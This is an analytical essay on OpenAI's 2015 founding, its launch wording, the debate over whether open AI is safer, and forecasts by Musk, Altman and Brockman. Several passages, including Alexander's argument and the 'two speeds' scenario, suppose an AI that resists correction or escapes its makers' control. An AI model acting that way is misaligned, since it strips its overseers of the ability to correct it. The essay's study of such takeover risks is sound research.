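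The only time period Brockman and Sutskever mentioned was "the next few years", in which they expected to spend a tiny fraction of the $1 billion. Such a small budget could mean that they thought human-level AI was far off, or that it would be cheap to build. OpenAI (2024) gave some support to the second explanation when it wrote that building AGI would take far more resources than its founders had first imagined. It added that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which together make roughly 13 to 14 per cent of the announced sum. OpenAI published those figures in response to a lawsuit by Musk, so it had an interest in how they looked, but it had no obvious reason to claim falsely that its founders had underestimated the cost of AGI.

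### Two wordings of one sentence

In the launch announcement, the founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website today ends the sentence with "as possible" instead of "as is possible safely".

There is very good evidence that OpenAI's original text included the word "safely". The blogger Patrick Durusau posted a complete copy containing the word at 11.55 on the night of the launch. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reproduced the same text that day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also quoted the sentence with "safely" on launch day, in *OpenAI and other news* (2015). The news agency AFP quoted it a day later in *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), and MIT Technology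 Review quoted it too.

The word's disappearance is harder to date. Future Timeline's *OpenAI* (2015) still included it on 16 December, but the blogger Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted the sentence without it on 17 December. These dates are consistent with OpenAI editing the sentence in the first week, but Alexander could have copied it from someone who had shortened it. Futurism's *Elon Musk Helps Launch OpenAI, Non-Profit Dedicated to Artificial Intelligence* also left the word out, but it paraphrased the sentence, so the writer could easily have dropped the word by accident.

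The word "safely" was in the announcement on 11 December, a version without it was circulating by 17 December, and OpenAI's page now lacks it. OpenAI has certainly changed other details on that page. The early copies invite readers to follow @open_ai on Twitter or write to an email address, while the page now lists the account as @OpenAI and gives no email address. None of these copies shows who removed "safely", or why.

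Dropping "safely" changes the meaning. The original wording implied that people should hold back a system if giving it to everyone would be dangerous. Without "safely", a reader can still take "possible" to include that limit but doesn't have to. The limit mattered because the founders also argued that sharing AI widely would make it safer. On 20 November, Altman had described a similar limit to Musk in a private email, since published by OpenAI. He wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

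"Safely" was also the only word related to "safe" in the announcement, so the current version has none. Six months later, OpenAI (2016) said its mission was to "build safe AI" and to spread AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible. That wording puts safety first, but it also changes what OpenAI would distribute, from AI itself to its benefits. A company can share the benefits of a system, such as a new medicine, while keeping the system to itself.

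### What the founders told interviewers

Musk spoke to Bloomberg at the launch, and MacDailyNews' *Elon Musk forms ‘OpenAI,’ an artificial intelligence nonprofit dedicated to saving humanity* (2015) reprinted some of his answers. In 2014 he had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and now he said that "if you're going to summon anything, make sure it's good". He said OpenAI aimed to find actions that "increase the probability of the future being better", and that he wanted no "negative surprises". In those answers he did not say when superhuman AI might arrive or estimate the probability of a better future.

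Wired magazine reported that Altman expected OpenAI to be a decades-long project that would surpass human intelligence. This agrees with his March estimate that SMI was "probably still decades away", and goes further than the announcement, which mentions only matching people. The forecast is loose, because a decades-long project could reach its goal early or late in that time. Wired was also summarising Altman's view, and may have presented an ambition as an expectation.

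Brockman also talked about decades, but he meant research in general. According to Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, OpenAI had been laying a foundation for research over "years and decades, not months", and Brockman said "you can't rush it". His model was Xerox PARC, the laboratory that created much of the modern personal computer, including its graphical interface. The interview probably dates from 2016, since he said OpenAI had started to become a reality "this past January", and it began work in January 2016. None of these remarks gives a date for human-level AI, and a plan to do research for decades is compatible with almost any forecast. Bell Labs did research for decades without expecting any single invention, and a laboratory that built human-level AI in its fifth year would still have plenty to study.

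### How the press received it

Some reporters treated OpenAI mainly as technology news. In *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, Higginbotham (2015) described AI to Fortune's readers as a technology used in self-driving cars, facial recognition and online advertising. AFP quoted the passage about how hard human-level AI was to predict, but also brought up "Terminator"-type killer robots, which Brockman and Sutskever had not mentioned.

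Adam Lashinsky, writing in Fortune three days after the launch, called the announcement a "manifesto" but was not frightened by it. His study of history suggested to him that people eventually harness technology, not the other way round. History is weaker evidence than he supposed, because no earlier technology could make its own plans, and that ability is the main reason Bostrom and Altman were afraid. Lashinsky also mentioned the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had replied to Bostrom that AI would empower people, not exterminate them. Lashinsky decided to keep AI on what he called the very long list of his concerns.

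MIT Technology Review's reporter spent the week of the launch in Montreal at NIPS, the largest technical conference on AI. One symposium there covered ethical questions, from unemployment to the survival of the human race. Most of the conference was about new mathematical methods for improving machine learning, which the reporter thought was "hardly the kind of thing to make you worry". But Altman thought the missing step might be an algorithm, and such an algorithm would probably first appear as a technical paper at a conference like this one.

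The philosopher Patrick Lin criticised the founders' aims but did not address when superhuman AI might arrive. In remarks that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) republished, he asked who gets to define a "good outcome for all", and noted that some of OpenAI's backers had libertarian views that much of the public might not share. He also pointed out that things can go wrong without a financial incentive. The founders had argued in the announcement that freedom from financial obligations would let OpenAI concentrate on doing good, but people with no profit motive can still build a dangerous machine by mistake.

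A MIRI writer who had talked with Altman and Brockman while they put their team together warmly welcomed OpenAI. The writer expressed optimism that it would produce promising research on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In November 2021 the same writer struck out the sentence about that optimism as potentially misleading and explained that the feelings behind it had been "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism". The original welcome had left out the pessimism, and OpenAI's founders may have been just as selective in what they published at the launch.

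### What the founders remember

Exactly ten years after the launch, Altman recalled in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that "15 nerds" had been trying to work out how to make progress, and that in the early days it was difficult to know what specifically to work on. They thought the goal mattered so much that it was worth working very hard for "even with a small chance of success". If he remembers this correctly, Wired's phrase about a project to surpass human intelligence described what he was aiming for more than what he expected OpenAI to achieve. His 2015 posts were just as unsure about how far away success was, which gives his account some support, though his memory may have changed and a founder whose company has succeeded may enjoy recalling long odds.

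He also wrote that AGI stopped seeming like "a crazy thing to consider" only after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He called superintelligence within ten more years "almost certain", which is firmer than The Decoder's "likely". He made this prediction in his own name, with a deadline at the end of 2035 and a rough probability, whereas Brockman and Sutskever had named only the event in the launch announcement.

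Brockman gave his own account in a 2026 Stratechery interview, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. As a young programmer he had read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and was struck by its idea of a "child machine" that would learn from rewards and punishments. At Harvard he asked to do AI research, but the language programs his professors showed him relied on hand-written rules, which he was sure would never scale to AGI. Deep learning took off after 2012, and some of his smartest friends from college went into the field. By 2015, he said, it felt as if "there was something real happening". He had run a weekly reading group at Stripe on the AI safety writing of that time, which he described as "more philosophy".

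He also recalled that in November 2015, before the launch, the founders had imagined an AI that would see the pixels on a screen, use a keyboard and mouse, and learn to do any task a person might want help with. He told Stratechery that Astra, the model OpenAI was about to announce, had "crossed the threshold" in using a computer. OpenAI took almost eleven years to get that far, which fits the "years and decades" he described to Business Insider.

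Brockman later said that the founders had at first pictured a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He and Sutskever seem to have had that picture in mind in 2015, when they wrote about what the world would need "when" human-level AI came within reach. They gave no date for human-level AI, and one would have been hard to check without an agreed moment of arrival.

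## The claim that sharing AI widely would make it safer

OpenAI's founders argued that spreading AI widely would be safer as well as fairer. Wired quoted Altman as saying that humanity is protected against a "Dr. Evil" because "most humans are good" and together they can contain the rest. He likewise expected "many, many AIs" to "work to stop the occasional bad actors". He worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

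His argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whatever OpenAI does.
2. The main danger is that one person, company or machine will have that power alone.
3. Most people are good.
4. Many AIs in mostly good hands can contain the few in bad ones.

Altman had put some of this to Musk in private emails that came out through Musk's later lawsuits. In May 2015 he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it might be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In June he wrote that "the distributed version of the future" seemed safest, according to Field's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

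The step from the third premise to the fourth is shaky. Suppose a million people have powerful AI and 1,000 of them want to do harm. The other 999,000, with good tools, should do well against fraud or theft, and they can survive the occasional failure. An engineered plague is different because one success is enough. If each of the 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The premise about good people also helps only if machines do what their owners want. A good owner would be little protection against a machine that was indifferent to people, which Altman himself had feared.

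### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered six days after the launch with a fable. In the 1920s, rich idealists fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. Their physicists discover a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, though a small mistake in building it will blow up half the world. The idealists send instructions to every household, and within a week explosions have destroyed both hemispheres.

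Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain to worry about. He said he would "cry tears of joy" if anybody at all had usable control over the first superintelligence. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the tests, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join her. If she publishes as she goes, she loses that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download her work and switch the machine on while she is still testing. Alexander therefore argued that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how soon the machine is switched on.

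Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI improved slowly, because many roughly equal AIs would then exist and it would matter who owned them. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which a machine as smart as a cow on 1 January could, by 1 February, have proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. In the version of his essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, he said explicitly that he believed AI would go from below human level to above it very quickly.

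His main evidence was evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more from spears to nuclear weapons. He suggested that once researchers found a few basic principles, they might reach human intelligence by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by multiplying that number by ten.

The evidence for a hard takeoff is weaker than it looks. People tens of thousands of years ago had much the same brains as the physicists who built the bomb, so most of the rapid progress that led to it came from accumulated, shared knowledge and is weak evidence of how fast a single mind can improve. Adding a zero also takes at least ten times the computing power. At the pace at which the top supercomputers improved between 2008 and 2022, that would take four to five years, unless someone already has the extra machines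 or can buy them. But Alexander did not have to show that a hard takeoff was likely, because even a modest probability makes publishing too risky if the human race is at stake.

He also thought the founders assumed that people would be able to control a powerful AI. Google Maps still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can fix that error, but a machine more capable than its makers might resist being fixed, just as humans would resist aliens who said they had created us, had meant us to eat our children, and now wanted to correct the mistake. On this view, sharing such a machine with a billion good people would give them something that none of them could control. Rapid progress makes the problem worse, because tests on a machine as intelligent as a cow may reveal little about how it will behave a month later, when it has far more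 ways to cause trouble.

Finally, Alexander asked why it would be so terrible for one company to have the best AI. He pointed out that Microsoft had once looked like an unstoppable monopoly, and Apple and Google outcompeted it. A government could break up a company that grew too strong, unless the company's AI became able to defeat the US military before officials could react, which would itself be a fast takeoff. This argument assumes that a company, not a government, has the best AI. If a government had the only advanced AI, nobody could break it up, and it could reach that position over twenty years as easily as in a month.

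### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom reached a more mixed conclusion in his paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which he first released in 2016 and the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practical.

He favored sharing in the short term. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so sharing lets more people use methods that already exist. Over a somewhat longer period, a lab that chose to share its basic research would probably speed up progress, but forcing every company to share might slow it by removing the profit from new ideas. He thought faster progress would probably do more good than harm at this stage. Self-driving vehicles, for instance, might eventually prevent most of the 1.2 million road deaths a year.

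Bostrom worried about the last stretch before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading teams will be close together, and the leader will be overtaken if it stops. He imagined a team whose AI works but whose controls need another six months. A team two years ahead can take the six months, but a team one month ahead would lose first place to somebody less careful. A team with a small lead would face the same problem if the safe version of its AI ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. More competitors also means more chances that one of them will go ahead regardless. If each team independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five teams and 88 per cent with twenty.

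A new lab can add to this pressure without publishing anything. A later blog post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, pointed out that DeepMind had once been far enough ahead to take its time and check its work. But a lead helps only if the developer uses it to work on safety, and Altman's email about Google suggests he did not want to rely on Google to do that.

Bostrom called the "many AIs" argument "quite problematic". He pointed out that competition among many modern humans did not protect other hominid species. Openness might even undermine the protection that having many AIs is supposed to give. Labs that share code will build similar machines, which may have the same flaw, so the AIs meant to contain a bad one could go wrong along with it.

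He did accept that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and he quoted Musk's hope that no "one person or a small set of individuals" would end up with an "AI superpower". But he thought it could also help a small group win. In a deliberately simple model, an AI requires k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r a year. A group of n researchers who work for y years finds all the ideas with probability

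(1 − e^(−rny))^k

If r = 0.01 and y = 10, a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding a particular idea, and a group of ten has a 63 per cent chance. If three ideas are missing and everyone works in secret, the group is about 290 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If others have already published two of them, the group is only 6.6 times as likely to find the last one. Openness would make the lone researcher a serious contender, and a lone researcher who had the final idea and enough hardware could become the sole owner Altman feared.

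If computing power is the bottleneck instead, shared ideas most help whoever has the most computers. Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, made this complaint in a private email to Musk in 2018. According to Field, he wrote that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale.

### The best case for sharing

A defender of the founders could accept most of this and still favour openness in 2015. Takeoff might well be slow, as it was in chess, and the systems of 2015 were too weak to threaten humanity. Bostrom himself thought that if advanced AI was reasonably far off, anything a lab published early would probably have spread by the final stage of development anyway, so early openness might do little harm.

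Concentrated power was also a familiar danger, since many rulers and companies had abused a dominant position by 2015, while no machine had escaped its makers. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, later defended open AI on similar grounds. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him as saying that the short-term dangers of proprietary AI are "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open systems. He regarded the catastrophe as imaginary, so his comparison won't persuade a reader who takes it seriously.

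The founders had also kept the option of withholding some work, although Altman told an interviewer at the launch that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Two months before the launch, he had privately proposed to Musk a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to Field. In April 2016 Wired's *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free* said that the researchers would eventually share "most---if not all" of their work. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, suggested how a lab might choose what to withhold. Papers are less dangerous than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. A lab could also publish the code that sets an AI's objective and withhold the code that pursues it, so that the public could check what the system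 was for.

Bostrom pointed out that if a lab can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI. A rival who expects OpenAI to stop sharing just before it develops advanced AI has as much reason to race as before.

### One discovery at two speeds

Suppose an open lab invents a training method that lets an AI improve its own software. The lab also notices that AIs trained this way sometimes resist correction, and fixing this takes 26 weeks. Ten groups, including the lab, could use the method, and all start at the same level. If the lab publishes the method, nine groups wait for the fix, but the tenth is careless and gets the method working in four weeks, which gives it a 22-week head start. If the lab keeps the method secret, nobody else discovers it for two years. The lab spends the first 26 weeks finishing the fix before it uses the method, which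 leaves it with a 78-week head start.

| | Ability doubles every two years | Ability doubles every week |
|---|---|---|
| Lab publishes: careless group compared with each careful one | 1.16 times as able | 4.2 million times as able |
| Lab keeps the secret: lab compared with each other group | 1.7 times as able | 3 × 10^23 times as able |

In the slow case, Altman is right. The careless group's AI is slightly better than any other, but it faces nine groups that together are far more capable. The fault probably shows up first in small accidents, and when the lab publishes its fix, everyone can use it. Secrecy would have given one lab a modest advantage but done little for safety.

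In the fast case, publishing is a disaster because by the time the nine careful groups are ready, the careless group has a machine that resists correction and is millions of times more capable than anything they could use against it. Secrecy avoids this but leaves the lab with power that nobody can check, which is the outcome the founders most wanted to prevent. If the abilities of the nine groups add up, the careless group overtakes all of them combined once the doubling time falls below about seven weeks. The people are equally good and the discovery is equally dangerous in both cases, so only the speed of improvement determines whether the careful groups can contain the careless one.

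Sutskever recognised this within weeks of the launch. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab DeepMind, sent Alexander's essay to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange, which was private at the time. Sutskever told Musk that the essay was about a hard takeoff. If one occurred, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He did not dispute that reasoning or say how likely a hard takeoff was. He answered that OpenAI should become less open "as we get closer to building AI", but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it would help with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". In 2024 OpenAI published the line about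 becoming less open, six years after it had said publicly in its charter that it expected to publish less.

Altman did not mention takeoff speed when he told interviewers that many AIs would stop a few bad ones, although in February he had written that progress might suddenly speed up. His argument works equally well whether superhuman machines arrive in 2025 or 2115, but it requires a gap of years, not weeks, between the first AI that is useful for defence and the first that nobody can contain.

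Sutskever's plan to become less open later also requires that gap, because a lab has to notice that it is getting close while it still has time to act. Choosing when to make that change is hard even with plenty of warning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of advanced models that anyone can download and adapt, found that developers still had no widely adopted standard for deciding when to release one openly.

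## Musk's dated warnings, 2014 to 2018

In November 2014, a comment by Musk appeared briefly on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," he wrote, and then "10 years at most". The end of that five-year period was less than four years away when he answered "Yup" in January 2016 to Sutskever's plan for a gradual retreat from openness.

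Musk had not meant to publish the comment. He had emailed it to John Brockman, who ran the site and had invited comments on *The Myth Of AI*, a piece by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Brockman took the comment down, but a visitor had already taken a screenshot and posted it on Reddit, according to Benson (2014), in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us in the next five years*. Some readers suspected a hoax, but Musk's representatives confirmed that he wrote the comment and said he would write something longer later, as Bednar reported for the news site redOrbit.

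Musk argued that progress in AI was "close to exponential" and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014, but readers had no way to check what he had seen there. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, still considered Musk's views extreme and expected things to "get serious in the decades to come". Hassabis had a business reason to sound calm, but he also knew far more about DeepMind's work than Musk did as an early investor.

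### What would have counted by 2019 or 2024

Musk gave two dates in the comment but did not specify what would happen. He wrote that he was not referring to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. He also wrote that the leading companies thought they could stop bad "digital superintelligences" from "escaping into the Internet", and added that this "remains to be seen". A month earlier he had talked about a machine that improves itself and decides that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of humans, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*. He therefore most likely feared that a general AI would escape its makers' control and do great harm. Nothing like that had happened by November 2019 or by November 2024.

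Members of the forum LessWrong considered lesser events in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion that began within a day or so of the comment. One pointed out that many disasters could fall between the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and Bostrom's paperclip machine. Another would have given Musk credit if bots had eliminated 10 per cent of jobs and caused unrest, or if narrow AI had helped black-market chemists to stay ahead of the law. Musk had excluded narrow AI, which rules out the two fatal crashes Metz mentions, in 2016 and 2018, in which Tesla's self-driving technology was in use, though they might have met this looser standard.

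He could also say that he had predicted only a risk. A risk can exist for ten years without anything happening, so on that reading no outcome could have proved him wrong.

One LessWrong member suggested a bet that would have forced Musk to be clearer. Musk would receive $100 immediately and pay back an enormous sum if AGI had not arrived in ten years. He would get the money before any catastrophe made it worthless, and the amount he was willing to promise would show how confident he was. Ignoring interest, someone 90 per cent sure of AGI within ten years should promise up to $1,000, because a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,000 costs $100 on average. Someone 50 per cent sure should promise no more than $200. Musk's comment is compatible with either level of confidence, or with a much lower one.

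### The survey he was answering

Musk next gave a public date for superhuman AI in June 2017, in reply to news of a survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had papers in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied, in May and June 2016. That was about twice as many people as in Müller and Bostrom's poll, and they were invited because of their published work rather than an interest in AGI. Respondents and non-respondents had similar seniority and citation counts.

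The survey used Müller and Bostrom's term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but defined it more strictly. HLMI would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". According to the survey team's own account, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents were to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

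Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance of it arriving within set numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10 per cent after nine years, in 2025, and 50 per cent after 45 years, in 2061.

The answers depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents got a different set of questions, which took them through several specific jobs before asking when machines could do every occupation. These are the median answers AI Impacts reported:

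| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until an even chance of HLMI | 40 |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 30% |
| Years until an even chance that machines can do every occupation | 90 |
| Chance that machines can do every occupation within 50 years | 3% |

The first two rows should agree, since an even chance in 40 years is a 50 per cent chance within 40 years. The gap between the first and third rows is stranger, because an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that does every task better than people can also do every occupation, yet respondents expected the occupations to take fifty years longer. Answers also varied greatly by place of study, with an even chance of HLMI within 30 years according to researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia and within 74 years according to those who had been undergraduates in North America. The date of about 2060 was an average over people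 who disagreed widely and would probably have given other dates if asked a slightly different question.

### "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040"

New Scientist covered the survey and tweeted that AI would be able to "beat us at everything by 2060, say experts". Musk replied on 5 June 2017, US time, "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo." He added that "2060 would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential", and wrote in a follow-up tweet, "I hope I'm wrong". Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030* reproduces both tweets.

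This forecast was much more definite than anything in Altman's posts or the launch announcement. It gave an eleven-year range for when AI would beat people at everything, and "probably" suggests Musk thought the chance was above one half. He was co-chair of OpenAI, but he gave the forecast as his own opinion ("imo") and didn't claim to speak for the organization.

Taken literally, the tweet also covers the 2040s, because any date before 2050 is closer to 2040 than to 2060. It is also unclear what the range refers to. Researchers saw an even chance of the machine arriving by 2060, and Musk may have meant that his own even-chance date fell in the 2030s. In that case he thought the machine about as likely to arrive after that date as before it, and its absence in 2041 would be only weak evidence against his forecast. If he meant that the machine itself would probably arrive between 2030 and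 2040, its absence in 2041 would be stronger evidence against it. As of December 2026, that period has not begun.

The tweet is also hard to reconcile with the Edge comment, which was about superintelligences that might escape. Those should not arrive a decade or more before machines that merely outdo human workers. A less capable AI could well become seriously dangerous years before AI beats people at everything, since a program could be a superb hacker and still be unable to fold laundry. Musk had probably either moved his dates back or never based both remarks on a single forecast.

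In private he gave a probability, which he never did in his public warnings. In a February 2016 email, which OpenAI published during its legal dispute with him, he wrote that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" within two to three years might not exceed 50 per cent but would likely exceed 10 per cent. Someone with that estimate could still expect such a machine to arrive in the 2030s.

### Was 2060 a linear extrapolation?

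Grace and colleagues asked people how likely HLMI was and averaged the answers, rather than extrapolating from past progress. The curves they fitted described each person's uncertainty, not the progress of AI. Most respondents were aware that the field was speeding up. Sixty-seven per cent said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 10 per cent said it had been faster in the first.

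The researchers surveyed put the same sort of event 40 or 90 years away depending on the question, so they were probably not following any trend line. Musk could still reply that they assume linear progress without noticing, and the survey can't rule that out.

The same survey included a linear extrapolation, but the 2060 figure did not depend on it. Respondents said how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. AI Impacts then calculated when the subfield would reach human-level ability at the same rate. The method came from Robin Hanson, who had found that it gave much later dates than asking people directly.

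Musk's objection does apply to that calculation. Take a researcher in 2016 with six years in a subfield, the median career length in the survey, who thinks it has come 10 per cent of the way. At a constant rate it needs another 54 years and arrives in 2070. If instead the rate of progress doubles every d years, the distance covered after t years is

D(t) = A · (2^(t/d) − 1)

where A is set so that D(6) is 10 per cent. The arrival date then depends on d:

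| Rate of progress | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Constant | 2070 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 2045 |
| Doubles every 14 years | 2040 |
| Doubles every 6 years | 2031 |

So exponential progress can lead to Musk's dates, but only if the doubling time is about 14 years or less. Musk didn't give a doubling time or say what was growing exponentially. Altman didn't say what was growing in his "double exponential" either. Musk was wrong about how the survey worked, but he may still turn out to be right that its date was too late.

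### How the range became a deadline

Futurism's *Elon Musk Thinks AI Will Beat Humans at Everything by 2030* left the later end of the range out of its headline, as did Teslarati. Fox News said computers would outmatch human brains "within just 13 years", though it quoted the full range a few lines later. Hunter-Hart's *Elon Musk Predicts When A.I. Will Completely Surpass Humans* reported the tweet accurately and ended by noting that 2030 was only 13 years away.

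The headlines changed Musk's forecast more than it appears, because they made the arrival of superhuman AI by 2030 his main prediction. If he put a 70 per cent chance on the years 2030 to 2040 and spread it evenly, each year would get about 6 per cent. The chance he gave to arrival by the end of 2030 would then be about 6 per cent plus whatever he allowed for earlier years.

Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* also presented Musk's Edge comment as a certain prediction, "Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years". The New Scientist tweet he replied to had said that AI "will" do something the original forecast gave an even chance of happening by about 2060.

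### Regulation, and the end of his time on the board

Six weeks after the tweet, on 15 July 2017, Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he said regulators normally act only after many bad things have happened and the public has protested for years. He thought that was tolerable for cars, planes and drugs, which harm some people but not society as a whole, but said that regulating AI only after such harm would be too late. He thought companies could not slow down alone because a competitor would crush them, so regulators had to make all of them pause and check that their systems were safe.

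He told the governors that robots would do everything better than people, "bar nothing", but he did not say when. His case for early rules depends only on a rough date. If a new agency took ten years to set up and machines overtook people in 2035, a government that waited for a disaster in 2028 would finish three years late. The case is weaker if AI causes smaller accidents well before then, because those would give governments their usual reason to act. In August he softened his demand on a Tesla earnings call, which Korosec (2017) quoted at length in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. He asked first for "insight", so that governments understood the technology before choosing rules, and denied that he wanted to stop its development.

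Oren Etzioni, the AI researcher who had earlier answered Bostrom, said in March 2018 that worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. The 2016 survey suggests otherwise. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 48 per cent wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority. But respondents thought good outcomes much more likely than bad ones, which is still a long way from Musk's position.

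In 2018 Musk was clearer about which machines he feared. At the South by Southwest festival in March he said that narrow AI "is not a species-level risk" but that digital superintelligence is (Syrmopoulos, *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*). In a documentary the next month he warned that whoever developed a "godlike" superintelligence could take over the world and rule it permanently as "an immortal dictator" (Ducharme, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*). He gave no date for either danger. He did predict at the festival that self-driving cars would be 100 to 200 per cent safer than human drivers by the end of 2019, though his record with such dates was poor. In January 2016 he had tweeted that in about two years a Tesla in New York would be able to drive itself to an owner in Los Angeles (Chirinos, 2022, *Elon Musk's wildest predictions about the future*),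 but no Tesla could do that two years later.

By then he had left OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2018) announced his departure on 20 February and said it would remove a possible conflict of interest as Tesla became more focused on AI. The notice has nothing about danger or timing. OpenAI later said that he had privately decided to leave because he thought it had no chance against Google, and that he planned to build a competing AGI at Tesla. In January he had written to his colleagues that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI published this account and the email while fighting him in court, but the email is in his own words. He apparently thought the race was so near its end that a lagging lab had no hope of catching up, though he again gave no year.

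By 2022 Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, a year before the start of the range he gave in 2017. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by the end of 2027 at the latest.

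## What Altman and Brockman said in 2016 and 2017

Musk attached years to his warnings, but his colleagues at OpenAI spoke about timing much more loosely. In the first months after the launch, seven of them answered questions on Reddit, and Futurism published a selection. One reader asked how far in the future a graphics card would have to come from to give someone today an even chance of building AGI within weeks. Karpathy didn't name a year. He wrote that with a card from 2100 he "wouldn't really know what to do with it right away", because he would still lack the data and the algorithms. He added that thousands of robots gathering data wouldn't be enough either, since nobody knew what objective to give them. He concluded that "we're quite far".

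Another reader asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety came into conflict. Brockman answered that only the mission was fixed and that openness was a tactic, so OpenAI would put safety first if it could not reconcile the two. Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that the team would be "extremely thoughtful" about distributing a discovery that made malicious AI easy to build. He told Musk something similar in private that January, so readers could have learned early on that OpenAI's openness had limits.

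### The Senate hearing

On 30 November 2016 Brockman testified at "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", a hearing chaired by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. It was Congress's first hearing solely on AI, according to *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a press release from Cruz's office.

"We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones," Brockman wrote in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, his written testimony to senators. He set a lower bar for "general" than the term AGI suggests. Such systems would have several abilities, solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. A household robot that could cook, clean and get around a blocked door would qualify even if it did all three worse than a person. He also cautioned that advanced AI "has seemed just around the corner for decades". The only future year in the statement is 2035,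 by which time the consultancy Accenture thought AI could double economic growth rates.

The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reported Brockman's view at the hearing that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", and that it was more useful to work on questions people could answer now. Altman had written "ten or one hundred years away" in 2015, so the two men may have shared a phrase. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told the same Senate committee that Brockman had put AGI "probably between 10 and 100 years away". The added "probably" matters a little, because it puts more than half of the probability inside the range.

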